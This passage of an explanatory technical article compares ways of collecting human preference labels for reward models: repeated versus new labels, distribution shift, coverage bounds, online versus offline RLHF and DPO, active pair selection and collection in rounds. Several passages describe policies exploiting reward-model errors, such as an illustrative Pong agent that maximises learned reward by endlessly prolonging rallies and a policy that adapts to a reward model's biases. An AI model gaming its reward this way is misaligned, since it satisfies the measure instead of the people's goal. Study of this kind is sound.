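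Experiments on language models offer only indirect evidence on whether to repeat labels or label new pairs. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) varied the accuracy of 40,000 simulated labels and, in a separate test, the number of labels from 5,000 to 40,000. Bradley–Terry reward models did better than ordinary classifiers when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong, but in the separate test the classifiers did better at every number of labels. A project with noisy single labels might therefore gain from fitting a different model, without paying for repeated labels. The study didn't compare repeated labels with new pairs at the same cost.

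In *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), adding 12 million unchecked preference pairs to a small starting set hardly improved the reward model, while 290,000 carefully selected and checked pairs were enough to beat the best earlier open model. This shows that systematic labeling errors and pairs that add no new information can't be treated like the independent errors in the table. It doesn't show that three crowd votes per pair would help as much, because the checking combined human work with AI models.

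Repeated labels can also help estimate each worker's reliability or find a minority view. They are valuable in a test set too, where wrong labels can make a good model look bad. *ResponseRank* (2025) trained its reward models on one of MultiPref's four answers per pair, drawn at random to imitate how projects usually collect labels, and tested them against the majority answer. A project could do something similar by labelling most pairs once and sending the same small sample to several people.

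A project that wants majority labels can get them for less by asking two people first and a third only when they disagree. With workers who are right 75% of the time, two will agree on 62.5% of pairs, so the average pair needs 2.4 answers instead of 3, and the labels are just as accurate. But the third worker has to wait until the other two have finished, and sees only the pairs they disagreed on, which are likely to be the hardest.

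## What goes wrong when the labels describe only old behaviour?

When all the labels are collected before training, the reward model learns only from behaviour that already exists. Training then changes the policy, and the reward model still scores anything new the policy does, but no human judgement supports those scores. Extra votes can correct mistaken labels, but they add no information about behaviour that annotators never saw. Researchers call this gap between the labelled behaviour and the new behaviour distribution shift. In *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026) name limited coverage and this kind of mismatch as fundamental challenges for all learning from stored data.

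Training also tends to widen the gap, because it pushes the policy towards whatever the reward model scores highly, including behaviour that the model overrates.

### A Pong player with no reason to score

The following model is an illustration, not an experiment. In the video game Pong, two players bat a ball back and forth, and a player scores when the opponent misses. Suppose the reward for a clip is

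$$r = -aL + bS$$

where $L$ is the number of points the agent loses and $S$ the number it scores. The true weights are $a = b = 1$, and the reward model has to learn them from comparisons. Suppose also that the recorded player is so poor that it doesn't score in any clip.

The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between the two clips' rewards:

$$r_1 - r_2 = a(L_2 - L_1) + b(S_1 - S_2)$$

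Since $S$ is zero in every clip, the second term is always zero. Annotators prefer clips with fewer lost points, so the reward model learns that losing points is bad. But it fits the labels equally well whether $b$ is 1, 0 or −5, and another 10,000 labels on the same recordings would not change that.

If $b$ starts at zero, fitting leaves it there. Here is how the resulting reward model would score three agents over a long session:

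| Agent | Points lost | Points scored | True reward | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Returns every ball but never attacks | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Attacks and usually wins | 5 | 20 | 15 | −5 |
| Attacks and always wins | 0 | 20 | 20 | 0 |

The learned reward never exceeds zero, so an agent that only prolongs rallies gets the highest reward possible. A perfect attacker would get the same reward, but an agent learning to attack would lose points along the way and get no reward for the points it scored. A few labelled clips that show a point being scored would solve the problem.

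A real reward model is a neural network with many more than two weights, so it could score an unfamiliar event far too high or too low.

### The same failure in a real agent

In one test in 2017, Christiano and colleagues gathered all the labels at the beginning of training instead of throughout it. On Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to extremely long volleys. They concluded that people need to give feedback during training, not just beforehand.

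A script produced the labels in this test by comparing the clips' true rewards, so human error can't explain the failure. Each Atari game used about 5,500 of these synthetic labels.

However, labels gathered at the start of training describe an agent that can barely play, and few sources would be less informative. The test shows that a beginner's mistakes may not be enough to define a good reward, but labels on a wider range of play, also gathered in advance, might not fail in the same way.

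### Equal numbers of human labels

For each language task, Ziegler and colleagues trained one policy with online human labels and another with the same number of human labels on the initial model's responses only. Annotators then compared the two policies' responses to 1,024 texts.

| Task | Labels for each policy | Online policy preferred |
|---|---|---|
| Continuing a story in a positive tone | 5,000 | 50% |
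| Continuing a story with vivid description | 5,000 | 52% |
| Summarising Reddit posts (TL;DR) | 60,000 | 64% |
| Summarising news articles (CNN/Daily Mail) | 60,000 | 65% |

The timing of the labels made no clear difference to style, but it mattered for summaries. For the Reddit posts, the paper's introduction gives 71% while its detailed results give 64%, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. The 64% is the safer figure because it comes from the detailed results.

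With 1,024 texts, sampling error would move these percentages by only about 1.6 points. Variation between training runs is a greater concern. Ziegler and colleagues warn that it is considerable, and that repeating runs with human labels is expensive. Their warning concerns another measure, overlap with human-written summaries. Online collection led by 3 points on that measure for news articles, but they say this gap could be largely noise. An odd result in their human evaluations also suggests how large the variation can be. On Reddit posts, annotators preferred the policy trained with 60,000 online labels to one trained with 30,000 only 40% of the time.

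Online collection did better on both summary datasets, and Ziegler and colleagues noticed that the policy trained on labels collected in advance often wrote inaccurate summaries. But the annotators who judged the policies also tended to prefer copied sentences, so part of the online policy's lead may come from having learned that preference more thoroughly.

Ziegler and colleagues suggest that the style tasks did not have this problem because they need so little data. Increasing the number of labels collected before training from 5,000 to 20,000 hardly helped, and annotators preferred the policy trained using more labels only 52% or 53% of the time.

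### What the recordings have to contain

Theorists measure how well recorded behaviour prepares a reward model for new behaviour with a ratio called coverage, or concentrability. For language models it is

$$C = \max_{x,\,y} \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\mu(y \mid x)}$$

where $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the new policy gives response $y$ to prompt $x$, and $\mu(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the source of the labelled responses does. A small $C$ means good coverage. If the new policy gives some response 20% of the time and the old one gave it once in a thousand, $C$ is at least 200. If the old policy never gave it, $C$ is infinite, as with the scored points in the Pong example.

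The ratio limits how much the reward model's errors can grow. If the model's average squared error is 0.01 on responses like the labelled ones, its average on the new policy's responses can be up to $C$ times as large. At $C = 200$, the limit is 2, which is enough to make the scores useless. This is the worst case, in which all the errors fall on responses that the new policy favours, but training tends to push the policy towards responses that the reward model scores wrongly.

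Theorists disagree more about which policies the ratio has to include than about the ratio itself. *Offline and Online KL-Regularized RLHF under Differential Privacy* (2025) defines two versions. All-policy coverage takes the largest ratio across all policies that training could produce, while single-policy coverage considers only the best policy. Single-policy coverage is much easier to achieve. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), it is also enough for ordinary offline reinforcement learning, where the recordings include the true rewards. If the best policy does things that the recordings never show, no algorithm can be guaranteed to do better than the policy that produced the recordings.

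Preferences can be more demanding because people judge a whole stretch of behaviour. Suppose a recorded robot passes ten corners, turns correctly at each one half the time, and reaches the next corner either way. A policy that always turns correctly makes each correct turn twice as often as the recorded robot. But only one recorded run in 1,024 gets every corner right, so the policy completes a fully correct run 1,024 times as often.

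*Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Uehara and colleagues, 2023) proves that stored comparisons of whole runs are enough to learn any policy the data cover. It also proves that some coverage of this kind is necessary, unlike in ordinary reinforcement learning. *Adversarial Policy Optimization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) concludes from this result that learning from stored preferences is strictly harder than learning from stored rewards.

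*When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) gives a more encouraging guarantee, which depends on the ratio for single steps (2 in the example). The difference probably comes from the kinds of reward each analysis allows. Zhan and colleagues let the reward depend on the whole run in any way. If the reward is a sum over steps, the right turn at each corner can be worked out from many imperfect runs. That would fit the maze robot that learned a full circuit from journeys that never completed one.

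### Old labels, fresh practice

Most research on online and offline training of language models keeps the human labels fixed and changes only how the policy uses them. *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) compares DPO with RLHF on the same stored labels, where RLHF uses a separate reward model and a penalty for moving away from the initial model. It proves that DPO needs data that covers every possible policy, while RLHF needs data that covers only the policies within a certain distance of the initial model.

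A simplified version of their argument shows why. Suppose the initial model answers a prompt with A half the time, B half the time, and never C. Annotators prefer A to B 60% of the time. With DPO's strength setting at 1, a policy that writes A 60% of the time and B 40% fits these labels perfectly. So does a policy that writes A 6% of the time, B 4% and C 90%, because DPO's loss depends only on the ratio of A to B. The labels therefore don't determine how often the policy writes C.

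If the policy writes its own responses during training, C will turn up among them. The penalty on a response is

$$\beta \ln \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\rho(y \mid x)}$$

where $\rho$ is the initial model and $\beta$ sets the strength. Since $\rho$ never writes C, the penalty on C is unlimited, and no bounded reward can make up for it. Training removes C without any further work by annotators.

Song and colleagues tested this idea by adding the penalty to DPO and calculating it on fresh, unlabelled responses. On Reddit summaries, their larger model's win rate, as judged by GPT-4, rose from 44.4% to 50.5%, and the model stayed closer to the initial model. The full method with a separate reward model still had a higher win rate.

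Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, doubt that coverage is the main explanation. They had a large preference model, in place of human annotators, label stored pairs from four datasets. They trained some policies directly on those pairs and others on the policies' own fresh responses, judged by a smaller preference model trained on the same pairs. The policies trained on fresh responses generally did better at the same distance from the initial model, and their best results were also better.

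Tang and colleagues tested coverage by saving all the pairs that one of these practising policies had produced, shuffling them, and training a new policy on them. The new policy had the same data in a different order, but on most datasets it did little better than policies trained on the original pairs. Light shuffling did no harm, so the responses don't have to come from the latest policy.

Coverage did seem to matter in some cases. On conversations from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots, the policy trained on shuffled data came close to the practising one. It also came close when Tang and colleagues replaced their training rule with one that imitates the preferred response. With larger models, the difference between the two policies shrank on two of three tasks.

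These results are compatible with Song and colleagues' theory, which says that a method like DPO needs data covering every policy it might drift towards. The shuffled data cover only the path that one policy took during training. But Tang and colleagues show that we can't predict how well training will go in practice from a guarantee about coverage.

The smaller preference model also became less accurate as the policy moved away from the stored pairs, which is direct evidence of distribution shift. Training on fresh responses therefore makes better use of old labels, but it doesn't stop them from going out of date.

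### Later evidence for and against

In *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026) analyse what happens when new preference labels arrive during training. Each batch moves the policy closer to the target, so its next responses cover the target better and the labels on them are more informative. They prove that a learner limited to pairs from the initial model improves much more slowly. The proof describes a worst case and assumes that annotators follow the Bradley–Terry formula exactly. If the stored responses come from a source other than the initial model, that source's coverage matters instead.

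*Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (2026) traces much of the gap to a different factor, the use of a separate preference model. In its controlled experiments, this model was critical to the advantage of methods that train in rounds. An offline method that learned from such a model narrowed the gap with much less computation. This agrees with Song and colleagues' conclusion that DPO loses something by skipping the reward model, and this remedy also requires no extra work from annotators.

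Training on fresh responses can give worse results than training on a fixed set. In *CroCo* (2026), a language model trained offline with DPO improved by about 0.6 over its starting point on Danish tasks and kept the gain. With online DPO, it stayed within 0.2 of the starting point and varied far more. *CroCo* attributes this to a feedback loop in which the policy kept adapting to the biases of an external reward model. The usefulness of new responses depends on the quality of the judgements on them, which in this experiment came from a model, not from people.

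*SIMPLEMIX* (2025) compares training on a model's own responses with training on responses from elsewhere, keeping the training method fixed. The model's own responses helped mostly on tasks with right and wrong answers, such as maths, and made little difference on open-ended tasks, such as creative writing. Ziegler and colleagues' results follow a similar pattern, with the model's own responses mattering more for summaries, which can be factually wrong, than for cheerful story endings.

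### More varied recordings

The most direct remedy is to label a wider range of behaviour. The recordings must contain the events that separate good behaviour from bad, but they don't have to show the whole task done well. For Pong, a project could add clips from a stronger player, or even from a weak one that sometimes scores.

For language models, adding better responses is less reliable. Tang and colleagues built a dataset in which both responses in each pair came from a highly trained policy. A new policy trained offline on this dataset improved only slightly on its starting point. The results were much better when at least one response in each pair came from the starting model. This may be because comparing two responses unlike anything the policy would write does little to improve the responses it does write.

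*InCo-DPO* (2025) found that the better source of preference pairs depends on the model. Mistral, a base model, learned more from pairs written by a much stronger model than from its own. But models that had already learned to follow instructions, such as Llama-3-8B-Instruct, did better with their own responses. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice for Direct Preference Optimization-based LM* (2025) reports that the better source also changes with the stage of training.

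A team can get some of the benefits of both old and new data without making annotators wait. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) describes generating a batch of the model's own responses before training and mixing it with older data. Kim and colleagues go further and calculate, before training, which responses would be most informative to compare. In theory, their method needs only two rounds of labels, however poor the initial model's coverage was. The proof assumes that a reward depends in a simple way on known features of a response, a condition that is harder to meet with long texts than in a mathematical model.

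### Penalties for leaving the labelled region

A penalty works when good behaviour lies near the labelled behaviour and the danger is that the policy will exploit errors further away. The result depends heavily on the penalty's strength, $\beta$. Suppose the initial model gives a certain response once in a thousand times, and the reward model scores it 1 point too high compared with all the others. The ideal policy under the penalty would give that response 0.7% of the time with $\beta = 0.5$ and 96% of the time with $\beta = 0.1$, because the error multiplies the odds by $e^{1/\beta}$, which is about 22,000 when $\beta = 0.1$. Ziegler and colleagues used 0.1 for news summaries and 0.03 for Reddit posts, though they stopped training well before a policy would reach this ideal.

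Theorists also study pessimism, which subtracts a margin from a score when few labels support it. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or $K$-wise Comparisons* (2023) gives an example with four actions, in which people compare one pair many times and another only once. If that single answer is misleading, an ordinary reward model leads to the wrong action. Its average loss stays above 0.1, while the pessimistic version's loss shrinks towards zero.

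The case for pessimism is strongest when the ordinary penalty is weak. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) argues that a policy can follow the fitted rewards directly, without pessimism. But *On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization* (2026) notes that the known guarantee for this approach includes the same factor of $e^{1/\beta}$. *Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits with Forward-KL Regularization under Single-Policy Concentrability* (2026) similarly reports that a guarantee needs either all-policy coverage or an exponential factor without pessimism, but only single-policy coverage with it. These guarantees give upper limits on the data required, so a real project may need much less. However, Song and colleagues consider Zhan and colleagues' version of pessimism too hard to compute for large language models.

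Neither remedy would have helped the Pong-playing agent. If the value of a scored point could be anything from −1 to 1, a pessimistic agent would assume −1 and avoid scoring. Pessimism helps prevent an agent from pursuing overestimated rewards, but it doesn't help the agent recognise a good outcome that nobody labelled.

### Tasks close to what the model already does

Labels on old behaviour are often enough if the goal is for the model to do more of something it already does sometimes. For example, an ordinary language model writes some cheerful continuations and some gloomy ones, so annotators can show which they prefer without waiting for a better model.

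A trained policy can stay "close" to the initial model and still give different responses. Ziegler and colleagues let the penalty for the positive-tone policy reach 10 before multiplying by $\beta$. A typical response was then about $e^{10}$, or 22,000, times as probable as under the initial model. By the simple ratio, coverage was very poor, yet labels collected in advance worked as well as online ones. The new responses were made of familiar parts, since a continuation was about 24 word fragments long and a factor of 22,000 requires each fragment to become only about 1.5 times as probable on average.

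Kim and colleagues therefore measure coverage by the features of responses rather than by whole responses, which can give a far smaller number. A team deciding whether it can collect its labels in advance can check whether the existing responses already vary in the quality it wants to improve. This condition is easy to meet for tone but harder for accuracy in summaries. A policy can start making kinds of mistake that the initial model rarely made, so annotators will have had little chance to rate them lower.

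## How many more labels does collection in advance need?

In the largest measured gap, collection in advance needed more than ten times as many labels as online collection. Asghari and colleagues trained one policy with 200,000 labels on the initial model's responses, and their best online method matched it with fewer than 20,000. That method showed annotators the current policy's responses and also chose which two to compare, so the difference reflects both newer responses and better-chosen comparisons. The annotators were simulated, so it is quite uncertain how far the result applies to people.

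### Four methods

All four methods started from the same 9-billion-parameter version of Gemma, Google's open-weight language model. They used the same 200,000 prompts, which ranged from maths to summarising, with one comparison per prompt. To measure progress, Asghari and colleagues had the trained and initial models answer 1,000 other prompts. The win rate is the average probability that the annotator would prefer the trained model's answer.

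| Method | Responses that annotators compare | Updates |
|---|---|---|
| In advance | Two random responses from the initial model | Fits the reward model to all the labels, then trains the policy |
| Periodic | Two random responses from the latest round's policy | Retrains both models after every 25,600 labels |
| Online | Two random responses out of 16 from the current policy | Adjusts both models after every 64 labels |
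| Online with selection | The two out of 16 whose comparison looks most informative | Adjusts both models and an estimate of uncertainty after every 64 labels |

In every method, the policy learns from the reward model's prediction of which of two responses would be preferred. If the reward model gives the first response a 70% chance of being preferred, the training signal is 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2 for the first and −0.2 for the second. The policy then becomes more likely to write the first response and less likely to write the second. A penalty keeps the policy close to a moving average of its recent versions, so it can move far from the initial model in small steps.

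Earlier online methods tended to collapse, with the win rate rising at first and then falling sharply. Asghari and colleagues prevented this by adding a small positive number, which they call an affirmative nudge, to every signal. A nudge of 0.02 would change the two signals above to 0.22 and −0.18. Stopping early or training more slowly also avoided the collapse but produced worse policies.

They don't explain why the nudge works. One plausible reason is that making a response less likely moves probability to other text, some of it worse than either response in the pair. The nudge returns a little probability to the kind of text the policy already writes.

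### Choosing the pair

Like Shin and colleagues, Asghari and colleagues looked for pairs on which several models disagree. They attached an ensemble of 100 small networks to the reward model, adding less than 5% to its size. Each network starts from different random weights and has a fixed random network added to it, which helps keep their predictions different. All 100 learn from the same labels. Their predictions come to agree on responses like those annotators have compared, but still disagree on unfamiliar ones.

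The policy writes 16 responses to each prompt, which makes 120 possible pairs. For each pair, every network in the ensemble predicts the probability that the annotator will choose the first response. The method then asks about the pair whose predictions vary most:

$$(Y_*, Y'_*) = \arg\max_{Y,\,Y'} \operatorname{Var}_z\left[P_z(Y \succ Y')\right]$$

where $P_z$ is the prediction of network $z$. If all 100 networks predict 50%, the variance is zero. If half of them predict 95% and half 5%, the average is still 50%, but the variance is about 0.2. The rule therefore passes over pairs that all the networks consider equally good.

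One prompt was to classify a comment about drinking water as positive or negative. The pair of responses with the lowest variance was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and the pair with the highest was "positive" and "Neutral". Random selection could have given an annotator the first pair to compare, and the model would have learned nothing from the label.

### Testing the tenfold figure

The simulated annotator was a reward model built on Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro language model. It sampled each answer from the Bradley–Terry probabilities, so its answers were sometimes inconsistent, especially on pairs with similar scores, but they were immediate and unaffected by fatigue.

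Annotators can also be inconsistent in particular directions. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, found this systematic inconsistency in two datasets. Removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. Collecting more labels doesn't cancel out these errors, and a method that learns faster from each answer could also learn the errors faster.

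The same simulator also evaluated the finished policies, so the win rate measures how well each method learned the preferences of one simulated annotator. A policy that had learned the simulator's quirks would score well, even though a real person might not like its answers.

The ratio of label counts also depends on how slowly the weaker method improves. Asghari and colleagues describe the win rate after $n$ labels with the curve

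$$w(n) = 1 - 0.5\left(\frac{n}{a}\right)^{-b}$$

where $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted to each method. Suppose $b$ is 0.1 for collection in advance. Ten times as many labels would then reduce the share of comparisons that the policy loses by about a fifth, say from 40% to 32%. On such a flat curve, a modest improvement in quality is equivalent to an enormous number of labels.

Asghari and colleagues also project, from two fitted curves, that a million online labels would match a billion gathered in advance, a 1,000-fold gain. They had 200,000 training prompts with one label each, so a billion labels is 5,000 times as many as any of their runs could have used. For the gain to grow from 10 at 20,000 online labels to 1,000 at a million, the number of offline labels needed to match would have to grow about 4.5 times with each doubling of the online labels. Small errors in the fit would change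 the projection greatly. If that growth were 3.5 times instead of 4.5, the gain at a million online labels would be about 230.

Other researchers can't easily check the measured result either. Asghari and colleagues say they did not intend to give enough detail for others to reproduce it, and the prompts come from an internal collection. They developed all four methods by trial and error, so the size of the gain depends partly on how much effort went into the baseline. They did help collection in advance in one way, by saving its policy at regular intervals and keeping the version that did best on a separate set of prompts.

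### From labels to hours

If each comparison takes a minute, 200,000 labels take about 3,300 hours of work and 20,000 take about 333. But annotators provide the 20,000 labels in about 313 rounds of 64, and they have to finish each round before the next update.

Eight annotators working at the same time could finish a round in eight minutes. Over the whole run, each would give about 2,500 labels in 42 hours of answering, and all eight would have to be available together. With collection in advance, a crowd of 1,000 could share the larger job, each giving 200 labels in 3 hours and 20 minutes at any time before the deadline. Whether the saving in labels justifies the extra waiting depends on how much the labels and the waiting cost.

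The hours also depend on how long each pair takes to judge. If selected pairs took twice as long as random ones, the smaller job would take 667 hours, and a tenfold reduction in labels would reduce the hours only fivefold.

### Fresh behaviour or better questions?

The two online methods use similar updates and differ mainly in how they choose the pair, so the gap between them is a fair estimate of the benefit of selection. Asghari and colleagues found that online collection did much better than collection in advance even with random pairs, and that selecting the pairs improved it further. They don't report how many labels each change saved.

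Freshness doesn't fully account for the first step, because the online policy also learned from 512 ordered pairs of responses for every 64 labels, compared with 128 for the policy trained on labels gathered in advance. The online method also included the nudge. The extra training takes computing time but no extra human labels, so a project that collects labels in advance could try it too.

An earlier experiment comes closer to isolating the effect of selection. In *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*, Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues (2024) trained the reward model but not the language model. Gemini Nano, a small Google model, wrote 100 responses to each prompt, and a simulated annotator compared two of them. In the final test, the system again wrote 100 responses and submitted the one that the reward model scored highest.

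The best selection method tested, double Thompson sampling, matched the performance of 30,000 random comparisons with about a tenth as many. It picks one network at random from an ensemble and takes the response that network scores highest out of the 100. It repeats this until it gets a different second response. Both responses are therefore plausible candidates for the best.

So selection alone can cut the number of labels needed by a factor of ten, at least in simulation. But choosing from 100 responses also changes which kinds of responses get labelled. The final system always submits a response that looks exceptionally good. Double Thompson sampling selects responses much like these for labelling, while a random pair usually contains two ordinary ones, so part of the method's advantage probably comes from reducing distribution shift.

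Dwaracherla and colleagues also tried choosing the pair with the highest variance, the rule that later worked well in the online experiment. It did very well at first, then fell far behind double Thompson sampling. They suggest that it kept gathering information about responses that earlier answers had already shown to be poor. In the later experiment the policy was improving, so there may have been fewer poor responses to ask about, but neither study tested this explanation.

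### Selection from ready-made responses

Selection can also save labels when the responses already exist. In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) had 30 open-weight language models answer the same set of about 60,000 prompts. For each prompt, a selection method chose one pair of responses, and a large language model judged the pair in place of a person. After each batch, they retrained the ensemble that guided the next choices.

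Melikidze and colleagues then used the finished datasets to train an 8-billion-parameter language model with DPO and a separate reward model. The table gives the improvement over the starting model on a scale from 0 to 1. They treat differences below 0.008 in the DPO column and 0.02 in the reward-model column as insignificant.

| How the pair is chosen | DPO | Reward model |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.046 | 0.278 |
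| Greatest uncertainty | 0.016 | 0.297 |
| Two plausible best responses (double Thompson sampling) | 0.023 | 0.224 |
| A plausible best and a plausible worst response | 0.127 | 0.312 |
| Largest quality gap on an optimistic estimate | 0.120 | 0.339 |
| Always a large and a small Qwen model, with no labels | 0.137 | 0.100 |

For DPO, the established selection methods did worse than random choice. Double Thompson sampling, the best method in 2024, often paired two strong answers, and Melikidze and colleagues argue that such pairs give DPO too little contrast to learn from. Their own two methods are designed to select pairs with a large gap in quality. With 5,000 to 10,000 labels, these methods gave better results than random selection did with 60,000, which is 6 to 12 times as many.

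The saving was much smaller for reward models. It took about 40,000 selected labels to match the full set without active selection, about a third fewer. The saving therefore depends on the type of model being trained, even with the same prompts, responses and judge.

The method in the last row of the table makes it unclear what the DPO savings mean. It needs no annotator, because it assumes that the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model always gives a better answer than the 0.6-billion-parameter one. It still had the highest average for DPO, mainly because of one of the four benchmarks. Much of the benefit in this experiment may come from the contrast between strong and weak responses, whoever labels them. A project that wants to learn what its own annotators prefer can't count on the same saving. The method also produced a poor reward model and did much worse with two alternatives to DPO.

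*Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment* (Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos, 2025) compares sampling strategies on a simpler problem. It simulates noisy comparisons between 100 items with hidden values and measures how well each strategy recovers those values. Its best method works like a Swiss chess tournament, in which players meet opponents with similar results. The method favours pairs whose outcome is hardest to predict by maximising $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the estimated probability that the first item wins.

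The tournament method used fewer than 2,500 comparisons on average, while a Bradley–Terry model fitted to random pairs needed more than 17,500, about seven times as many, to do better. But 100 items make only 4,950 different pairs, so 17,500 random comparisons cover each pair three or four times on average. A chatbot's reward model has to score responses that nobody has compared, which the simulation doesn't test.

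Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos acknowledge that a tournament is less practical because it needs the results of one round to arrange the next, while a project can prepare all its random pairs before annotators start. They also tried a compromise in which the first half of the comparisons were random and the rest followed the tournament rule. With a budget of about 550 comparisons, this compromise did worse than the Bradley–Terry model with random pairs.

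### When selection saves nothing

If the responses are already fresh, choosing among them may add little. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) trained four language models of up to 7 billion parameters using online DPO, with AI judges as annotators. It compared random pairs with pairs chosen in two steps, first taking the prompts on which the model was least certain what to write, then the pairs with the largest gap in implicit reward.

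Selecting pairs did not consistently improve win rate over using random pairs, and each cycle of questions and updates took about 20 times as long. But selection helped prevent collapse in one weak model, Gemma-2B. When that model learned to be harmless from random pairs, its average score on general benchmarks fell by 9.55 points with one of the judges, and the drop varied widely between runs. With selected pairs, the score hardly changed. Stronger models benefited much less.

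This is evidence against one selection rule, which doesn't use an ensemble to find disagreement as the Google DeepMind method does. Oh and colleagues acknowledge that other rules might do better, but they suggest a reason that could apply more widely. A capable model's own responses may already be varied and relevant enough for it to learn most of what it needs from random pairs.

In Ziegler and colleagues' two style tasks, collection in advance needed about as many labels as collection on fresh responses. The tenfold figure comes from a broad mixture of prompts, so it may not apply to a project with a narrow aim.

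Some labels need no annotator. Muslimani and Taylor (2024), in *Leveraging Sub-Optimal Data for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, recorded 50,000 steps of simulated robots moving at random and gave every step the lowest possible reward. The reward model learned from these steps first, then from preferences. This significantly improved learning in 23 of 36 tests with simulated teachers and never made it significantly worse. The researchers also reported success in a study with 16 people, which they considered essential because simulated and human feedback can lead to different results.

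### Are informative pairs harder to judge?

A selection rule can produce very hard questions if it assumes that people always answer correctly. *Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a robot learning how fast it should move, between 0 and 10 metres per second. Under that assumption, the most informative question would divide the range in half, so the robot asks whether its owner prefers 4.9 or 5.1 metres per second, and the owner can't tell the difference.

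Their alternative subtracts the person's expected uncertainty from the robot's:

$$\text{information} = H(\text{answer}) - \mathbb{E}_{\omega}\left[H(\text{answer} \mid \omega)\right]$$

Here $H$ measures uncertainty in bits, and $\omega$ stands for what the person wants. Suppose the robot is considering two equally likely possibilities for $\omega$. If the person would choose between the clips at random under both, the robot and the person each have 1 bit of uncertainty about the answer, so the answer gives no information about $\omega$. If the person would choose the first clip 95% of the time under one possibility and 5% under the other, the robot's uncertainty is still 1 bit, but the person's is only 0.29 bits. The answer then gives 0.71 bits of information, and the person finds it easy to give.

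Bıyık and colleagues tested this with 15 people watching simulations and 12 watching a real robot arm. Each person answered 15 questions from this method and 15 from an older one, volume removal, without knowing which was which. On all the tasks, people rated the new questions as easier. In the simulations, they also saw fewer pairs they couldn't tell apart, and preferred the behaviour the robot learned from the new questions. Informative questions therefore don't have to be hard, though people didn't compare them with random ones.

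The advantage may fade as learning continues. In simulations for *Active Preference Learning using Maximum Regret* (2020), an entropy-based rule began with easy questions but offered more pairs of similar paths from about the seventh question. Some of this shift is unavoidable. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) argues that only decisions close to the point where a person would change their mind reveal their exact preferences, and those decisions are probably the hardest to make. A project that needs only a rough reward model can stop before reaching them.

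The language-model experiments above used simulated or AI annotators, so they can't show how long people would take to label the selected pairs. The variance rule should avoid many nearly equal pairs, but the networks' predictions can also differ widely for two responses that a person finds almost equal.

Some evidence suggests that people's answers on close pairs are less reliable. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared chatbot responses and judged the same pairs again three days later. They chose the same response in 74% of cases (34 of 46) where their original preference had been strong and 59% (17 of 29) where it had been slight. With so few answers, this gap could be due to chance. The researchers nevertheless trained their reward model only on the 291 strong preferences among 821 usable judgements, leaving out most of the annotators' work.

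In the repeat test, individuals matched their own earlier choices only 68% of the time. Dwaracherla and colleagues' simulator gave the same answer twice about 62% of the time, so its noise is not excessive, even as a model of a single annotator. They had interpreted this noise mainly as disagreement between people, and thought it unlikely that one person would answer the same question differently on different occasions.

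If harder pairs take longer, a project should choose questions by the information they are expected to yield per minute. *Beyond Labels* (2026) proposes dividing the expected information in an answer by the burden of giving it. If burden is measured in time, a comparison worth 0.7 bits that takes 90 seconds yields 0.47 bits a minute, while one worth 0.4 bits that takes 30 seconds yields 0.8. A project that selected by information alone would choose the first, and would collect fewer labels but use more of its annotators' time. The researchers estimated the burden of different kinds of question for a word-classification task. To apply the rule, a project collecting preference labels would first have to time its own annotators on a sample of pairs.

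## Does collecting in rounds keep the advantages of both?

Collecting labels in rounds keeps most of the benefits of online labels and removes most of the time pressure. But annotators have nothing to label while the policy retrains, and the pairs tend to get harder with each round.

In 2019, Ziegler and colleagues proposed collecting labels in rounds, after they had trouble collecting them online. Engineers fit a reward model to labels on the initial model's responses and freeze it while the policy trains. People then compare the new policy's responses, and the cycle repeats. Because human labels are expensive, the dataset stays small enough that engineers can refit the reward model from scratch each round, using every label collected so far.

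They planned to do this in future work and had not tested it. But they cited Li and colleagues (2016), who simulated a simple dialogue task and found that online and batched training performed similarly.

Collecting in rounds addresses all three complaints about online collection. Labelling, reward fitting and policy training become separate steps, so engineers can rerun one until it works without restarting the others. The vendor can take much longer over each batch and can discard a poor worker's answers before they reach the reward model. A project could also write new test questions for each round from the latest policy's responses, so that workers couldn't tell them from real ones.

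Some distribution shift remains, because the policy keeps changing while the reward model is frozen. But each round has to cover only part of the distance. For any response $y$, the changes in its probability over five rounds multiply:

$$\frac{\pi_5(y)}{\pi_0(y)} = \frac{\pi_1(y)}{\pi_0(y)} \times \frac{\pi_2(y)}{\pi_1(y)} \times \cdots \times \frac{\pi_5(y)}{\pi_4(y)}$$

In the positive-tone task, training made a typical response about 22,000 times as probable as it was under the initial model. Five equal rounds could produce the same change by multiplying its probability by about 7.4 each time. The reward model would then score responses much closer to the ones people had just compared. Real rounds are unlikely to be equal, though, and most of the shift could happen in the first.

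### Closer contact with labellers

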